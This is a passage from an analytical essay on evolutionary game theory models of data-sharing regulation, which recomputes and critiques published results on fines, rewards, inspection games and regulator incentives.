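| (1,1,1) | 2F + R₁ + L₁ > C₁ | 2F + R₁ + L₂ + αV₁ > C₂ | P + R₂ > C₃ |

Preparing good data has a cost, so C₁ is positive and (1,0,0) cannot be stable. Li and colleagues also assume that P exceeds C₃, which rules out the other three corners where regulators are idle. The four remaining candidates all have active regulation.

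### The full-cooperation example

With the values above, the payoff differences are

A = 8z + 8y − 8, B = 8z + 8.4x − 0.4, C = 5xy + 2.

Li and colleagues start all three populations at one half, so x = y = z = ½. At this point, A = 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, B = 4 + 4.2 − 0.4 = 7.8 and C = 1.25 + 2 = 3.25. Multiplying each by ½ × ½ gives the initial rates of change, x' = 0, y' = 1.95 and z' ≈ 0.81.

So the share of providers releasing good data does not change at first. If these rates hold for 0.1 units of time, the share of users taking data rises to 69.5% and the share of active regulators to about 58%, while half the providers still release good data. At that point A is about 2.2, so releasing good data now has the higher payoff, and x starts to grow at a rate of about 0.55. In a finer calculation, x reaches about 91% by time 0.5 and exceeds 99% by time 1. Li and colleagues likewise report that all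 three curves level off before time 1.

At (1,1,1), A = 8, B = 16 and C = 7, so the eigenvalues are −8, −16 and −7. Small deviations therefore die out fastest among users. The eigenvalues match the losses in the payoff table, where a provider that switches alone falls from 0 to −8, a user from 9 to −7, and a regulator from 7 to 0.

Li and colleagues suggest adding random changes of behaviour as a next step. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) study equations of this kind for several populations in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, and a strict Nash equilibrium survives as a stable state close to the original corner. Full cooperation in this example is robust to members switching at random at a rate of 0.1 and landing on either option equally often. About 0.6% of providers would then release poor data at any time, and about 0.3% of users would decline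 data.

### How large F has to be

If only F changes, the corner (0,0,1), with poor data and no users, is stable only if 2F < 8 and 2F + 5.6 < 6, which requires F below 0.2. Full cooperation is stable if 2F + 8 > 8, which holds for any positive F. The other corners are unstable for every positive F. The system therefore has two stable states when F is between 0 and 0.2, and full cooperation is the only stable state when F is above 0.2.

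The payoffs for F = 0.1, with all regulators active, show why both states can last. The provider's payoff comes first.

| | User takes data | User declines |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | −3.9, 5.1 | −7.9, −3.1 |
| Poor data | −4.1, −0.3 | −0.1, −0.1 |

If users take data, a provider loses slightly less by releasing good data than poor data. If users decline, preparing good data wastes 8, so releasing poor data is much better for the provider. Providers move toward good data only when more than 97.5% of users take data, and users move toward taking data only when more than 2.4% of providers release good data. Providers' payoff is −3.9 under full cooperation, far worse than the −0.1 they get when nobody uses their data.

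Above 0.2, any starting mixture leads to full cooperation. Regulating always has a higher payoff than idling, so z approaches 1. Once nearly all regulators are active, users get a higher payoff from taking data than from declining it, even if all of it is poor, so y also approaches 1. A is then approximately 2F, which is positive, so providers switch to good data.

The example's F of 4 is thus 20 times the minimum this result requires. Raising F within this range only speeds up the change. Near full cooperation, the provider's eigenvalue is −2F, so the share of poor data shrinks at a rate of 8 when F is 4, but only 0.5 when F is 0.25. With F at 0.25, quality also falls at first from the even start and recovers only after about 94% of users are taking data.

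F can be this small because the benefit R₁ and the avoided loss L₁ happen to add up to exactly 8, the cost of good data. If that cost were 10, full cooperation would need an F above 1.

### Three scenarios that end badly

Li and colleagues also give a set of values for each of the other three candidate corners, with F = 3 in each. Raising F would solve the problem in all three cases, provided everything else stayed the same.

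| End state | Outcome | F above which only full cooperation is stable |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | poor data, users decline | 3.95 |
| (0,1,1) | poor data, users take it | 4.5 |
| (1,0,1) | good data, users decline | 3.7 |

These thresholds support the paper's advice that regulators should consider raising rewards and penalties. In the first scenario, however, the existing F is enough to make full cooperation stable, although Li and colleagues present only the bad outcome. Good data costs a provider 8 and is worth 10 in rewards, avoided fines and reputation when users take it. A user pays 10 to acquire good data and gains 13.5 compared with declining. Cooperation fails from the even start because only half the regulators are active at first. If all regulators were active from the beginning, the system would reach full cooperation even with only half of providers and half of users cooperating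 at first. A regulator in that position might do better to start enforcement at full strength than to increase F.

The third scenario shows a flaw in L₂, the loss to a user whose competitors exploit good data. No user takes any data at (1,0,1), yet the payoff table still subtracts L₂ from each user's payoff. The loss should grow with y, the share of users who take data. Correcting this would leave (1,0,1) stable with the published values, but users' payoffs would then depend on y.

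### Rewards that nobody pays for

F appears in the payoffs of providers and users but not in the regulator's. The regulator therefore pays nothing for rewards, however large F is, and no one receives the fines.

Suppose the regulator pays the rewards. At full cooperation it owes F to the provider and F to the user, so regulating yields 9 + 5 − 7 − 2F, or 7 − 2F. At F = 4 that is −1, while idling yields 0. Regulators would give up, and full cooperation would no longer be stable. Without them, a provider gets −4 from good and poor data alike, so nothing holds quality in place. Letting the regulator keep the fines would not help at this corner, since nobody there pays one. (A regulator that lives on fines has other reasons to act elsewhere.)

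Full cooperation is then stable only for F between 0 and 3.5. The main example still works with a smaller F, but the bad scenarios ending at (0,0,1) and (1,0,1) do not. They need F above 3.95 and 3.7 respectively, and in both the regulator would stop at 3.5. In the (0,0,1) scenario, following the advice would also destroy the good state that already exists at F = 3. Only the scenario ending at (0,1,1) allows a large enough F, because its regulator would continue at any F below 6.

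Other models include this expense. In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) make the cost of rewards proportional to the number of people who cooperate and the cost of punishments proportional to the number who do not. Rewards therefore cost the most when everyone cooperates. In the model of Wang and colleagues, where the local government pays the rewards, full compliance under active supervision is never stable.

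Using the same F for rewards and fines hides the difference between them. If the regulator replaced the reward of 4 and the fine of 4 with a single fine of 8, providers and users would have the same incentives, and the regulator would still earn 7 at full cooperation. Once the regulator pays for the rewards, the advice should be to raise the fine.

But, as with the medical institutions, a fine on poor data does not stop providers from withdrawing if releasing nothing costs them nothing. When every user takes data, good data earns a provider 4 from R₁ plus its reward and costs 8, so the provider would withdraw unless the reward exceeded 4. The regulator would not pay that much to both providers and users, but it could pay providers alone, because users already gain 8 by taking good data without any reward or fine. Paying providers between 4 and 7 and users nothing would keep all three parties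 participating.

### Fining users who decline data

Under regulation, a user who declines data pays F even if the data is poor. This rule is odd for open data, which Li and colleagues define as data the public can freely access and use.

In the scenario that ends at (0,1,1), for example, poor data is worth 6.4 to a user but costs 10 to acquire, so a user who takes it loses 3.6. Under regulation, a reward of 3 for taking the data cuts this loss to 0.6, while a user who declines is fined 3. Every user therefore takes the data, even though it is worth less than it costs. A regulator who judged the policy by the number of downloads would mistakenly think it was working.

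The outcome in the main example depends largely on the rule. Without F, a user who takes poor data loses only 0.4, so a very small F is enough to make all users take it. Providers of poor data then lose credibility and miss out on R₁, and these losses together equal the cost of preparing good data. Users who take poor data against their own interest therefore push providers to improve.

If F applied only to providers, (0,0,1) would remain stable until F reached 4, instead of 0.2. Without users, a provider would improve its data only if 2F exceeded the full cost of good data. Full cooperation would still be stable for any positive F, so the range of F with two stable states would be 20 times as wide. The example's F would be exactly at the upper end of that range. Raising F on providers would still be sound advice, but F would have to be much higher.

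*Revenue Distribution Behavior of the Authorized Operation of Public Data* (2026) models public data in China with a more plausible rule. The government fines buyers who obtain data illegally by colluding with the operator that sells it, and rewards those who buy it lawfully. A government has reason to stop such collusion. However, buyers in this model cannot choose to go without the data, so the model cannot show whether anyone would want it.

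A fine for declining data would also be hard to enforce usefully, since a user could avoid it by downloading a file and never opening it. The model's payoffs leave out this possibility because they assume that every user who takes data extracts its value.

### A regulator that always gains by regulating

Li and colleagues assume that P exceeds C₃ because they argue that regulation must cover its own costs to promote sharing effectively. In the main example, this makes the regulators' payoff from regulating at least 2 higher than from not regulating, whatever providers and users do. The share of active regulators can therefore only rise, which leaves a game between providers and users in which F applies. A fixed rule could replace the regulators without changing the possible end states, although the initial share of active regulators can still affect which one the system reaches.

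Much of F's apparent effect also depends on this assumption. If P were 3 instead of 9, regulating would lose money unless xy, the product of the shares of good providers and active users, exceeded 0.8. At (0,0,0), where nobody cooperates, a regulator that switched alone would lose 4, a user 0.4 and a provider 8, so the state would be stable. F does not appear in any of these losses, because idle regulators neither fine nor reward anyone. Full cooperation would also be stable, but no increase in F could make (0,0,0) unstable, so the advice would have to start with the regulator's funding. Li and colleagues' parameter sweeps set P at 3 and C₃ at 5, contrary to their assumption.

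The model does not specify who provides P, which matters for whether full cooperation is worth having. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measure social welfare as the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends. They show that the best incentive for welfare can differ from the cheapest one or the one that produces the most cooperation.

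Nguyen and colleagues find that when a reward costs the institution exactly what the recipient gains, there is a single best reward size, beyond which welfare falls. This gives little reason to cap rewards here, because they count welfare only while the population is mixed. A large reward therefore scores worse largely because it brings full cooperation sooner. Their basic subtraction is more useful than this finding.

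In the main example, the three payoffs at full cooperation add up to 0 + 9 + 7 = 16. Of this, 8 consists of rewards that somebody must fund. If P is also just a payment from a public budget, another 9 must be subtracted, leaving −1. Full cooperation is then slightly worse than nobody doing anything, which is worth 0. Good data taken by users without regulation would be worth 1. If P instead stands for a real public benefit of regulation, such as fewer privacy breaches, full cooperation is worth 8.

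## Penalties and what the regulator itself stands to gain

In the open-data model, the regulator is always better off regulating, so it never has a reason to stop. Most real regulators have to fund each inspection, and an inspection that finds nothing wrong brings them little benefit. The standard model of this problem is the inspection game, in which one party may break a rule and the other may pay to check.

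### The inspection game in numbers

Suppose complying with a data-sharing rule costs a provider 4, and a provider caught violating it pays a fine of 10. An inspection costs the regulator 2. The regulator gains 8 from catching a violator, perhaps in credit with its superiors, but the fine goes to the treasury.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Provider complies | −4, −2 | −4, 0 |
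| Provider violates | −10, 6 | 0, 0 |

In every cell of the payoff matrix, one party would gain by switching. A provider facing an inspection prefers to comply, a regulator facing a compliant provider prefers not to inspect, and an uninspected provider prefers to violate. The only equilibrium is mixed, so each party chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

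If the regulator inspects with probability z, violating costs the provider 10z on average and complying costs 4. The two are equal when z is 40%. If the provider violates with probability v, an inspection brings the regulator 8v on average and costs 2, so the regulator is indifferent when v is 25%.

If the fine doubles to 20, the provider is indifferent when 20z = 4, so the inspection rate falls to 20%. The regulator's indifference condition, 8v = 2, doesn't include the fine, so the violation rate stays at 25%.

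The larger fine saves money because it takes half as many inspections to keep violation at the same level. But a fine deters violation only if it exceeds the cost of complying. With a fine of 3, providers would violate even if the regulator inspected all of them. Raising the fine to 10 cuts violation from 100% to 25%, and raising it further leaves violation at 25%.

The result changes if the regulator keeps the fine on top of the 8, because the regulator's condition then becomes (8 + fine) × v = 2.

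| Fine | Who receives it | Inspection | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | treasury | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | treasury | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | regulator | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | regulator | 20% | 7% |

Cheaper inspections reduce violations through the same condition. If better software cut the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1, the violation rate would fall from 25% to 12.5%. A subsidy that cut the cost of compliance from 4 to 2 would halve the inspection rate but leave the violation rate at 25%.

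### Tsebelis's argument and the replies

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to stay at home with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain does not depend on the person's decision, but the driver faces police who are also deciding whether to patrol. Tsebelis calls treating the driver's problem like the umbrella problem the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A ministry would commit it by multiplying the current inspection rate of 40% by the new fine of 20 and predicting that every provider will now pay 4 to comply because the expected fine is 8. The prediction fails because the inspection rate will not stay at 40%.

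Tsebelis makes a general claim about games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning no equilibrium in which each player picks a single option. In these games, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's equilibrium behaviour. Tsebelis finds the same fallacy in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), Tsebelis challenges two schools of criminology, one that would improve social conditions and one that would raise penalties. Both remedies change the potential offender's payoffs, so in the inspection game they both change how often the police inspect.

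The articles drew many replies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that the articles' criticism of policy analysis based on decision theory still held after these replies. Tsebelis answered the critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two richer models, one in which neither side has complete information about the other and one in which the players have more than two options. In both models, penalties changed the behaviour of the police but did not change the level of crime.

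The result depends on the regulator being free to adjust its inspection rate. Suppose a statute requires it to inspect 30% of providers each year. Raising the fine from 10 to 20 then raises the expected fine from 3 to 6, and providers go from all violating to all complying. The ministry's calculation is correct in this case because the inspection rate doesn't respond to what providers do.

A forward-looking regulator can get the same effect without a statute. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) models a single long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders. This setup is closer to a national data regulator than a model with a population of inspectors would be. The inspector does as well as it would if it could commit to an inspection rate in advance.

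The inspection rate a regulator would commit to depends on what it is rewarded for. In the example above, inspecting slightly more than 40% of providers makes them all comply and costs the regulator about 0.8 per provider. Inspecting slightly less than 40% lets them all violate, and the regulator then nets 6 from each one it inspects, or about 2.4 per provider overall. A regulator that values only catches would choose the lower rate. It would choose the higher rate only if each violation also lowered its payoff by more than 3.2 in some other way, such as through public blame.

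Raising the value of catching a violator from 8 to 12 raises that threshold from 3.2 to 4.8, which makes this regulator less willing to deter violations. Doubling the fine instead lowers the threshold from 3.2 to 1.6, because a credible threat then needs only half as many inspections and leaves fewer violators to catch. A heavier fine can therefore reduce violations after all if the regulator can commit.

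### Enforcement and violation in cycles

In the replicator version, v is the share of providers violating and z the share of regulators inspecting:

v' = v(1 − v)(4 − 10z)

z' = z(1 − z)(8v − 2)

When more than 25% of providers violate, inspecting gives regulators a higher payoff than not inspecting, so more of them inspect. Once more than 40% of regulators inspect, violation starts to fall. When violation drops below 25%, inspection declines, and eventually violation rises again. The mixed equilibrium is a rest point, but its eigenvalues are purely imaginary (about ±1.9i), so the system circles it in closed loops, like Friedman's buyers and sellers. Small loops take about 3.3 units of time.

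Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, showed that the average violation rate over these oscillations equals the equilibrium value. Dividing the second equation by z(1 − z) gives the rate of change of ln(z/(1 − z)) on the left and 8v − 2 on the right. Because z returns to its starting value over a full loop, the left side averages zero, so v must average 25%. The fine does not enter this calculation. Andreozzi also extended the result to a wide class of rules under which options with higher payoffs spread.

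The fine does affect the size of the swings. Suppose the system is at equilibrium, with 25% violation and 40% inspection, when the government doubles the fine. Violation first falls to about 5%. Inspection then declines, and violation rebounds to about 58% before the cycle returns to its starting point. The new fine would therefore look like a great success if evaluated at the low point, but would appear to cause violations if evaluated half a cycle later.

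Andreozzi's result also holds if some players always choose the option with the best worst case. For a provider that means complying, which costs 4 whatever the regulator does. Suppose 30% of providers always comply. The others then violate more often, 36% of the time on average, so the overall violation rate still averages 25%. Persuading providers to always comply lowers that average only if more than 75% of them are persuaded, because too few potential violators then remain to make inspection worthwhile, and the rest violate freely.

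### Chance and neighbours

These results assume very large populations whose members meet at random. Two studies each drop one of these assumptions, and neither finds a simple relation between fines and violations.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (*European Physical Journal B*, December 2025), Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At each step, one citizen and one inspector play, compare their results with those of another pair, and may copy whoever did better. Because the populations are finite, chance eventually eliminates one option in each, and copying cannot bring it back. They ran 100,000 simulations for each set of parameter values and counted how often crime died out.

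Crime almost always disappeared when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. With a very large penalty, the loop passes so close to zero crime that chance can easily remove the last offenders. With a penalty barely above the gain, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when nearly all inspectors inspect, so the share who inspect swings close to 100%. Chance can then remove the last inspector who doesn't inspect, and crime dies out.

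Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that policy should aim for either extreme, light penalties or heavy ones. The case for light penalties is weak because it requires inspectors to keep inspecting at a loss long after crime has ended. They continue only because no one who doesn't inspect is left to copy, whereas a real agency would remember that it could stop. The case for heavy penalties depends on nobody rediscovering violation after it has died out, which is hard to assume for data rules when new firms keep entering the market. Both results would need checking again if members occasionally tried an abandoned option.

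When inspectors are extremely few, the outcome depends on the starting point rather than the size of the penalty. With the values used above, if 10% of citizens violated at the start, the inspectors would quickly give up and everyone would end up violating. If 50% violated at the start, nobody would end up violating. The inspectors adapt much faster than the citizens because one member of each population reconsiders at every step. With a tenth as many inspectors as citizens, each inspector reconsiders ten times as often as each citizen. Real small agencies may not adapt this quickly.

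*Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) models criminals, inspectors and ordinary people, who neither offend nor inspect, on a grid. Each person interacts with four neighbours and tends to copy those who do better. When inspection costs and temptation are both low, the three groups displace one another in a cycle across the grid. Criminals displace ordinary people, inspectors displace criminals, and ordinary people displace inspectors because they bear no inspection costs.

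Outside that range, the outcome can change abruptly. In one series, the gain from crime was 20% of the fine and the inspector's reward was 50%. The cycles continued as the cost of inspection rose, until it reached about 56% of the fine and inspectors took over completely. At about 61%, criminals took over instead.

Because these costs and gains are measured relative to the fine, a heavier fine lowers both ratios. If the reward stays the same fraction of the fine, raising the fine can move the system from universal crime to a population of inspectors, and then to recurring crime. Perc and colleagues conclude that higher fines do not always reduce crime in their model. Their inspectors are ordinary members of the population, though, so the model fits firms that police one another better than it fits a state agency.

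### What keeps a regulator at work

In a three-party model, full sharing with an active regulator is stable only if the regulator would be worse off going idle when everyone complies. Fines cannot provide that incentive because nobody is paying them, so the regulator needs some other gain that remains when there are no violations.

One change to the inspection game shows this. Suppose the regulator also receives a bonus from the budget for each inspection that finds a compliant provider. With a bonus of 1, inspecting is worth 8v + (1 − v) − 2, and the equilibrium violation rate falls from 25% to about 14%. With a bonus of 3, the regulator gains 6 from inspecting a violator and 1 from inspecting a compliant provider, so it always inspects. Since the fine of 10 exceeds the cost of complying, every provider complies, and this state is stable. However, the budget must keep paying the bonuses,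 and the regulator inspects far more than the 40% that a credible commitment would require.

The gain must depend on being active, since anything the regulator receives either way cancels from its decision.

A regulator paid from fines stops supervising as sharing spreads, because there are fewer violations to fine. Sharing continues without supervision if it now benefits providers anyway, either because partners reciprocate or because neglect harms them even without a fine. If providers were sharing only to avoid the fine, violations return, the regulator resumes supervision, and the cycle repeats. The published data models divide between these two outcomes.

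| Model | Regulator's gain from being active when providers comply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, open data | 14 in income and rewards, against a cost of 7 | active regulator beside full sharing |
| Liu and colleagues, medical data | better reputation | active regulator beside full honesty in the first scenario |
| Wang and colleagues, data security | no fines, against 19 in supervision costs and rewards | compliance with idle local governments |
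| Yang and colleagues, data trading | at most 5 in fines, against an extra cost of 6 | cycles in the baseline |

Much of the apparent disagreement among these papers about whether strong regulation lasts therefore comes from the payoffs they assign to the regulator. Anyone applying these models to a real agency would need to find out how its budget and standing change when violations become rare.

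### Laboratory tests

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the inspection game with people playing for money. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reports two experiments on the game with 196 participants in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then put them in groups of four, which it reshuffled every round. Each group had two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each of them.

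A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points for each inspection and received 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a caught thief was set at 6 points for 15 rounds and at 25 points for another 15. One experiment began with the low punishment and the other with the high one.

With these values, theory predicts a theft rate of 50% under either punishment, and an inspection rate that falls from 83% to 20% as the punishment rises. Inspection did fall, but by less than predicted. Theft also fell, and was more strongly affected than inspection. People stole more than half the time under the low punishment and less than half the time under the high one.

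Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who misjudge how others behave or who choose partly at random, and concluded that people do both. They argue that punishment deters because people don't reason as strategically as the equilibrium requires. The cycles described above may also explain part of the effect. After the fine increases, violations should fall at first and rise again only once inspection has declined, and 15 rounds may be too few to show that rise. Under either explanation, Tsebelis's result poorly predicts how people first respond to a new fine.

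Conversely, the theory predicts that a larger reward for inspectors will reduce violation and leave inspection unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examines this prediction.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violation, but that bonuses encourage it when the regulator pays them. Suppose the regulator in the example above must pay 2 to every compliant provider it inspects. Inspecting a compliant provider now costs it 4, so inspection is worthwhile only if more providers violate, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 25% to 40%. If the treasury paid the bonus instead, the rate would stay at 25%.

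In the experiment, an employer decided whether to inspect while a worker chose high or low effort. In *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing on the work, Nosenzo and colleagues report that fines were effective but bonuses did not make people work harder. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. Employers did better with fines, but workers earned less than they did without them. A data regulator that relied on fines alone might likewise raise the total value of sharing while leaving providers worse off.

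Longer relationships can favour rewards. In *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (2015), Nosenzo and colleagues had the same pairs interact repeatedly and found that rewards did better than sanctions when employers could use them without inspecting first. An employer could then reward good work without paying for an inspection. A regulator might manage something similar with a handful of large data holders, but could not with thousands of anonymous providers.

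### Fines that rise with violation

Under a fixed fine, the system keeps cycling because the difference between a provider's payoffs from violating and complying does not depend on the share of providers who violate. A fine that rises with this share, v, creates that dependence. Suppose the fine is 40v, so that it equals 10 when 25% of providers violate. The resting point is still 25% violation and 40% inspection, but a rise in violation now makes violating less attractive even before regulators respond.

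In the Jacobian, the providers' diagonal entry changes from 0 to v(1 − v) × (−40z), which is −3 at the resting point. The eigenvalues become about −1.5 ± 1.2i. Their real parts are negative, so the swings die away and the mixed state is stable.

The violation rate becomes steadier without falling, because the regulator's condition is still 8v = 2. It settles at 25%, which was its average before. Lowering it would take cheaper inspections or a larger gain for the regulator.

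Another flaw of the formula 40v is that the fine is less than the cost of complying when fewer than 10% of providers violate, so even a regulator that always inspected could not make everyone comply. A fine of 6 + 16v avoids this because it never falls below 6. It also equals 10 at the resting point and damps the swings, though more slowly than 40v.

A fine that shrinks as violations spread destabilizes the system. If courts grow lenient once everyone is breaking a rule, the diagonal entry becomes positive and each swing is larger than the last. Several data papers recommend adjustable penalties, but whether these stabilize or destabilize the system depends on the direction of the adjustment. A fine that depends on what other firms did may also be hard to defend in court.

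Regulators can get the same damping by adjusting inspection. In *Inspection—Corruption Game of Illegal Logging and Other Violations*, Kolokoltsov (2021) assumes that the probability of detection rises with the share of violators, because governments spend more on enforcement when crime is common. Suppose that probability is 10% plus half the violation rate, and that a caught firm loses its illegal gain and pays a fine of twice that amount. Violating stops being profitable when detection reaches one third, so the violation rate settles at about 47%. Doubling the fine lowers the detection needed to 20%, and the violation rate falls to 20%. The heavier fine reduces violations because the inspection budget follows a rule, so inspectors cannot choose to inspect less in response to it.

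Kolokoltsov's main result concerns fines that grow with the size of the violation. In the model, a corrupt local inspector takes a share of a firm's illegal gain as a bribe, and a central authority makes occasional checks. In a numerical example, the bribe is a quarter of the gain, and an inspector caught taking it drops to a job that pays $5,000 less.

The table below applies Kolokoltsov's formula for the violation rate at which bribery stops being profitable. It compares a fine of ten times the bribe with a fine that grows with the square of the bribe. Both fines equal $250,000 when the bribe is $25,000.

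| Illegal gain per violation | Fine on inspector | Violation rate | Average illegal gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | either | 7.3% | $7,300 |
| $1,000,000 | proportional, $2.5 million | 8.9% | $89,100 |
| $1,000,000 | squared, $25 million | 1.0% | $9,700 |

As violations get larger, total illegal gains grow without limit under the proportional fine, but in this example they never exceed $10,000 per firm under the squared fine. Kolokoltsov calls this the principle of quadratic fines.

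The size of the firm matters for a similar reason. In a model of governments, digital platforms that may abuse personal data, and users who may help supervise them, current fixed fines have too little effect because the platforms are worth so much. The proposed remedy is to tie fines to turnover and revenue.

In the inspection game, suppose a platform ten times as large as the provider above would have to give up 40 to comply. A flat fine of 10 would not deter it even if the regulator inspected every time. If more than a quarter of all providers were such platforms, there would always be enough violators to justify inspection. Inspectors would therefore always inspect, the small providers would all comply, and the platforms would keep paying the fine as a business expense. A fine proportional to size would be 100 for the platform, and an inspection rate of 40% would then deter both large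 and small providers.

The platform model paper also suggests high taxes as a substitute when the government does not supervise, citing France's 3% tax on digital services. A tax at that rate would be a weak deterrent because it leaves the platform 97% of the revenue from abusing data. It would change the decision only of a platform that barely gained from the abuse.

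## Rewards, compensation and the value of access

When a regulator withdraws, sharing lasts only if the parties still gain from it, either through payments between themselves or through using the data.

*A Tripartite Evolutionary Game Analysis of Enterprise Data Sharing Under Government Regulations* compares these sources of gain in one model. Two identical firms each choose whether to share their data, so each can be both provider and user. A government chooses whether to regulate.

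### Two firms and a government

A firm incurs a cost of 10 when it opens its data and gains 15 when it keeps them exclusive. A partner's data are worth 80 to a firm that also shares and 70 to one that withholds. A firm that shares alone loses 20 because its partner can exploit the imbalance, and each firm loses 10 if neither shares. A firm that receives data also owes its partner a compensation fee f (CE2 in the paper), but the fees cancel when both share.

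Without regulation, one firm's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 80 − 10 = 70 | f − 10 − 20 = f − 30 |
| Firm withholds | 15 + 70 − f = 85 − f | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Gain from sharing | f − 15 | f − 35 |

Regulation adds 35 to the gain from sharing in both columns, because a firm that shares avoids a fine of 20 and receives a reward of 15. Suppose a share p of each population of firms shares data and a share z of governments regulates. The firms' payoff difference is then

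A = f − 35 + 20p + 35z.

A government that regulates pays a cost G. It collects 40 in fines if neither firm shares and pays 30 in rewards if both do, so its payoff difference is

C = 40 − G − 70p.

The government also gains 100 when both firms share and loses 50 when neither does. These amounts are the same whether or not it regulates, so they cancel when its payoffs from the two choices are compared.

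The paper finds three corners that can be stable and illustrates each with a scenario. Each corner lists the government, the first firm and the second firm in that order, where 1 means that the government regulates or that a firm shares.

| Scenario | Regulation cost G | Cost of opening data | Fee | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50 | 10 | 10 | (0,0,0), no regulation and no sharing |
| II | 20 | 80 | 20 | (1,0,0), regulation without sharing |
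| III | 30 | 10 | 50 | (0,1,1), sharing without regulation |

In Scenario II, the government collects 40 in fines at a cost of 20, so it gains from a policy that produces no sharing. A fine above 70 would make the firms share while regulation lasted, but the government would then stop regulating, and each firm would gain 65 by withholding again.

### Why the fee decides the outcome

Starting from Scenario III, the paper varies the cost of regulation from 5 to 100, and the fine and the reward each from 2 to 100. The firms always end up sharing and the government idle, so these changes affect only the speed of convergence, whereas changing the fee changes the end state.

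The payoff table explains both results. At a fee of 50, even without government regulation, a firm gains 35 by sharing if its partner shares and 15 if its partner withholds. Fines and rewards therefore only strengthen an incentive the firm already has. Once both firms share, the government saves its regulation cost plus 30 in rewards if it stops regulating. The condition for sharing to last therefore does not include the fine or the reward.

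The fee continues after the government exits because the firms owe it to each other. When all firms share, each pays 50 and receives 50, so the fee has no net cost. It discourages withholding because a firm that withheld its data would still owe the fee but would no longer receive one.

The paper also finds that larger rewards slow the firms' move to sharing, and suggests that firms delay so they can enjoy the rewards for longer. Players who follow a replicator equation cannot plan ahead like this. In the equations, a reward always makes sharing more attractive while regulation lasts, so it can slow sharing only by making the government stop regulating sooner.

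### Two stable states at a fee of 20

According to the paper, the conditions for its three stable corners exclude one another, so the system has at most one stable state. Scenario I is a counterexample when the fee is 20 instead of 10.

| Corner | Government's gain from switching | Each firm's gain from switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 35 = −15 | stable |
| (0,1,1) | −30 − 50 = −80 | −(20 − 15) = −5 | stable |

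The published conditions lead to the same result, because all three of their inequalities hold. The no-sharing outcome requires 2 × 20 < 50 for the government and 20 + 10 < 10 + 15 + 20 for the firms. The full-sharing outcome requires 15 + 10 + 70 < 20 + 80.

With no regulation and both firms equally willing to share, A = 20p − 15, which is zero at p = 75%. Sharing spreads above that rate and dies out below it. The paper starts some of its Scenario III runs with all three shares at 20%, 50% or 80%, and all of them end in full sharing. With Scenario I values and a fee of 20, only the run starting at 80% would end that way. In the run starting at 50%, regulation fades before it can raise the firms' sharing rate above 75%.

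The three scenarios miss this case because their fees jump over it. With the firms' values from Scenarios I and III and no regulation, the fee divides the game into three ranges:

- Below 15, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 15 and 35, each firm does best by copying its partner, so both outcomes are stable.
- Above 35, sharing is better whatever the partner does.

Fines can also change the outcome in the middle range. At a fee of 20 and a regulation cost of 50, raising the fine from 20 to 26 makes it worthwhile for the government to regulate when nobody shares. Regulation then draws the firms into sharing, and full sharing is the only stable corner. The government still withdraws eventually, but by then the firms no longer need regulation to keep sharing. The finding that fines affect only speed therefore holds for Scenario III, where the fee already determines the outcome,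 but not for the whole model.

### A low fee and no stable corner

The paper reports that when the fee in Scenario III falls from 50 to 10, the system settles on regulation without sharing. But under its equations, a fee of 10 gives A = −25 + 20p + 35z and C = 10 − 70p, and at every corner at least one party gains by switching strategies.

| Corner | Who gains by switching | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | government, by regulating | 10 |
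| (1,0,0) | either firm, by sharing | 10 |
| (1,1,1) | government, by stopping | 60 |
| (0,1,1) | either firm, by withholding | 5 |
| (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) | government, by stopping | 25 |
| (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) | the firm that shares, by withholding | 25 |

The reported end state is inconsistent with the second row. Under regulation, a firm that shares alone gets 10 − 30 + 15 = −5, while one that withholds gets 5 − 20 = −15, so it does better by sharing. With these values, regulation without sharing would be stable only if the fee were negative.

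The first four rows form a loop like the enforcement cycles of the inspection game. Governments regulate, firms share, governments stop regulating, and firms withhold. The equilibrium inside the loop has about 14% of firms sharing and 63% of governments regulating, but it is unstable. The swings grow because sharing is more attractive to a firm when its partner shares, and the system stays near each corner for longer on each pass.

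This may explain the reported result. From an even start, more than 90% of governments regulate and fewer than 10% of firms share between about times 0.7 and 1.2. A simulation stopped in that interval would appear to have settled on regulation without sharing, but sharing recovers soon afterwards.

### Taking data without giving any

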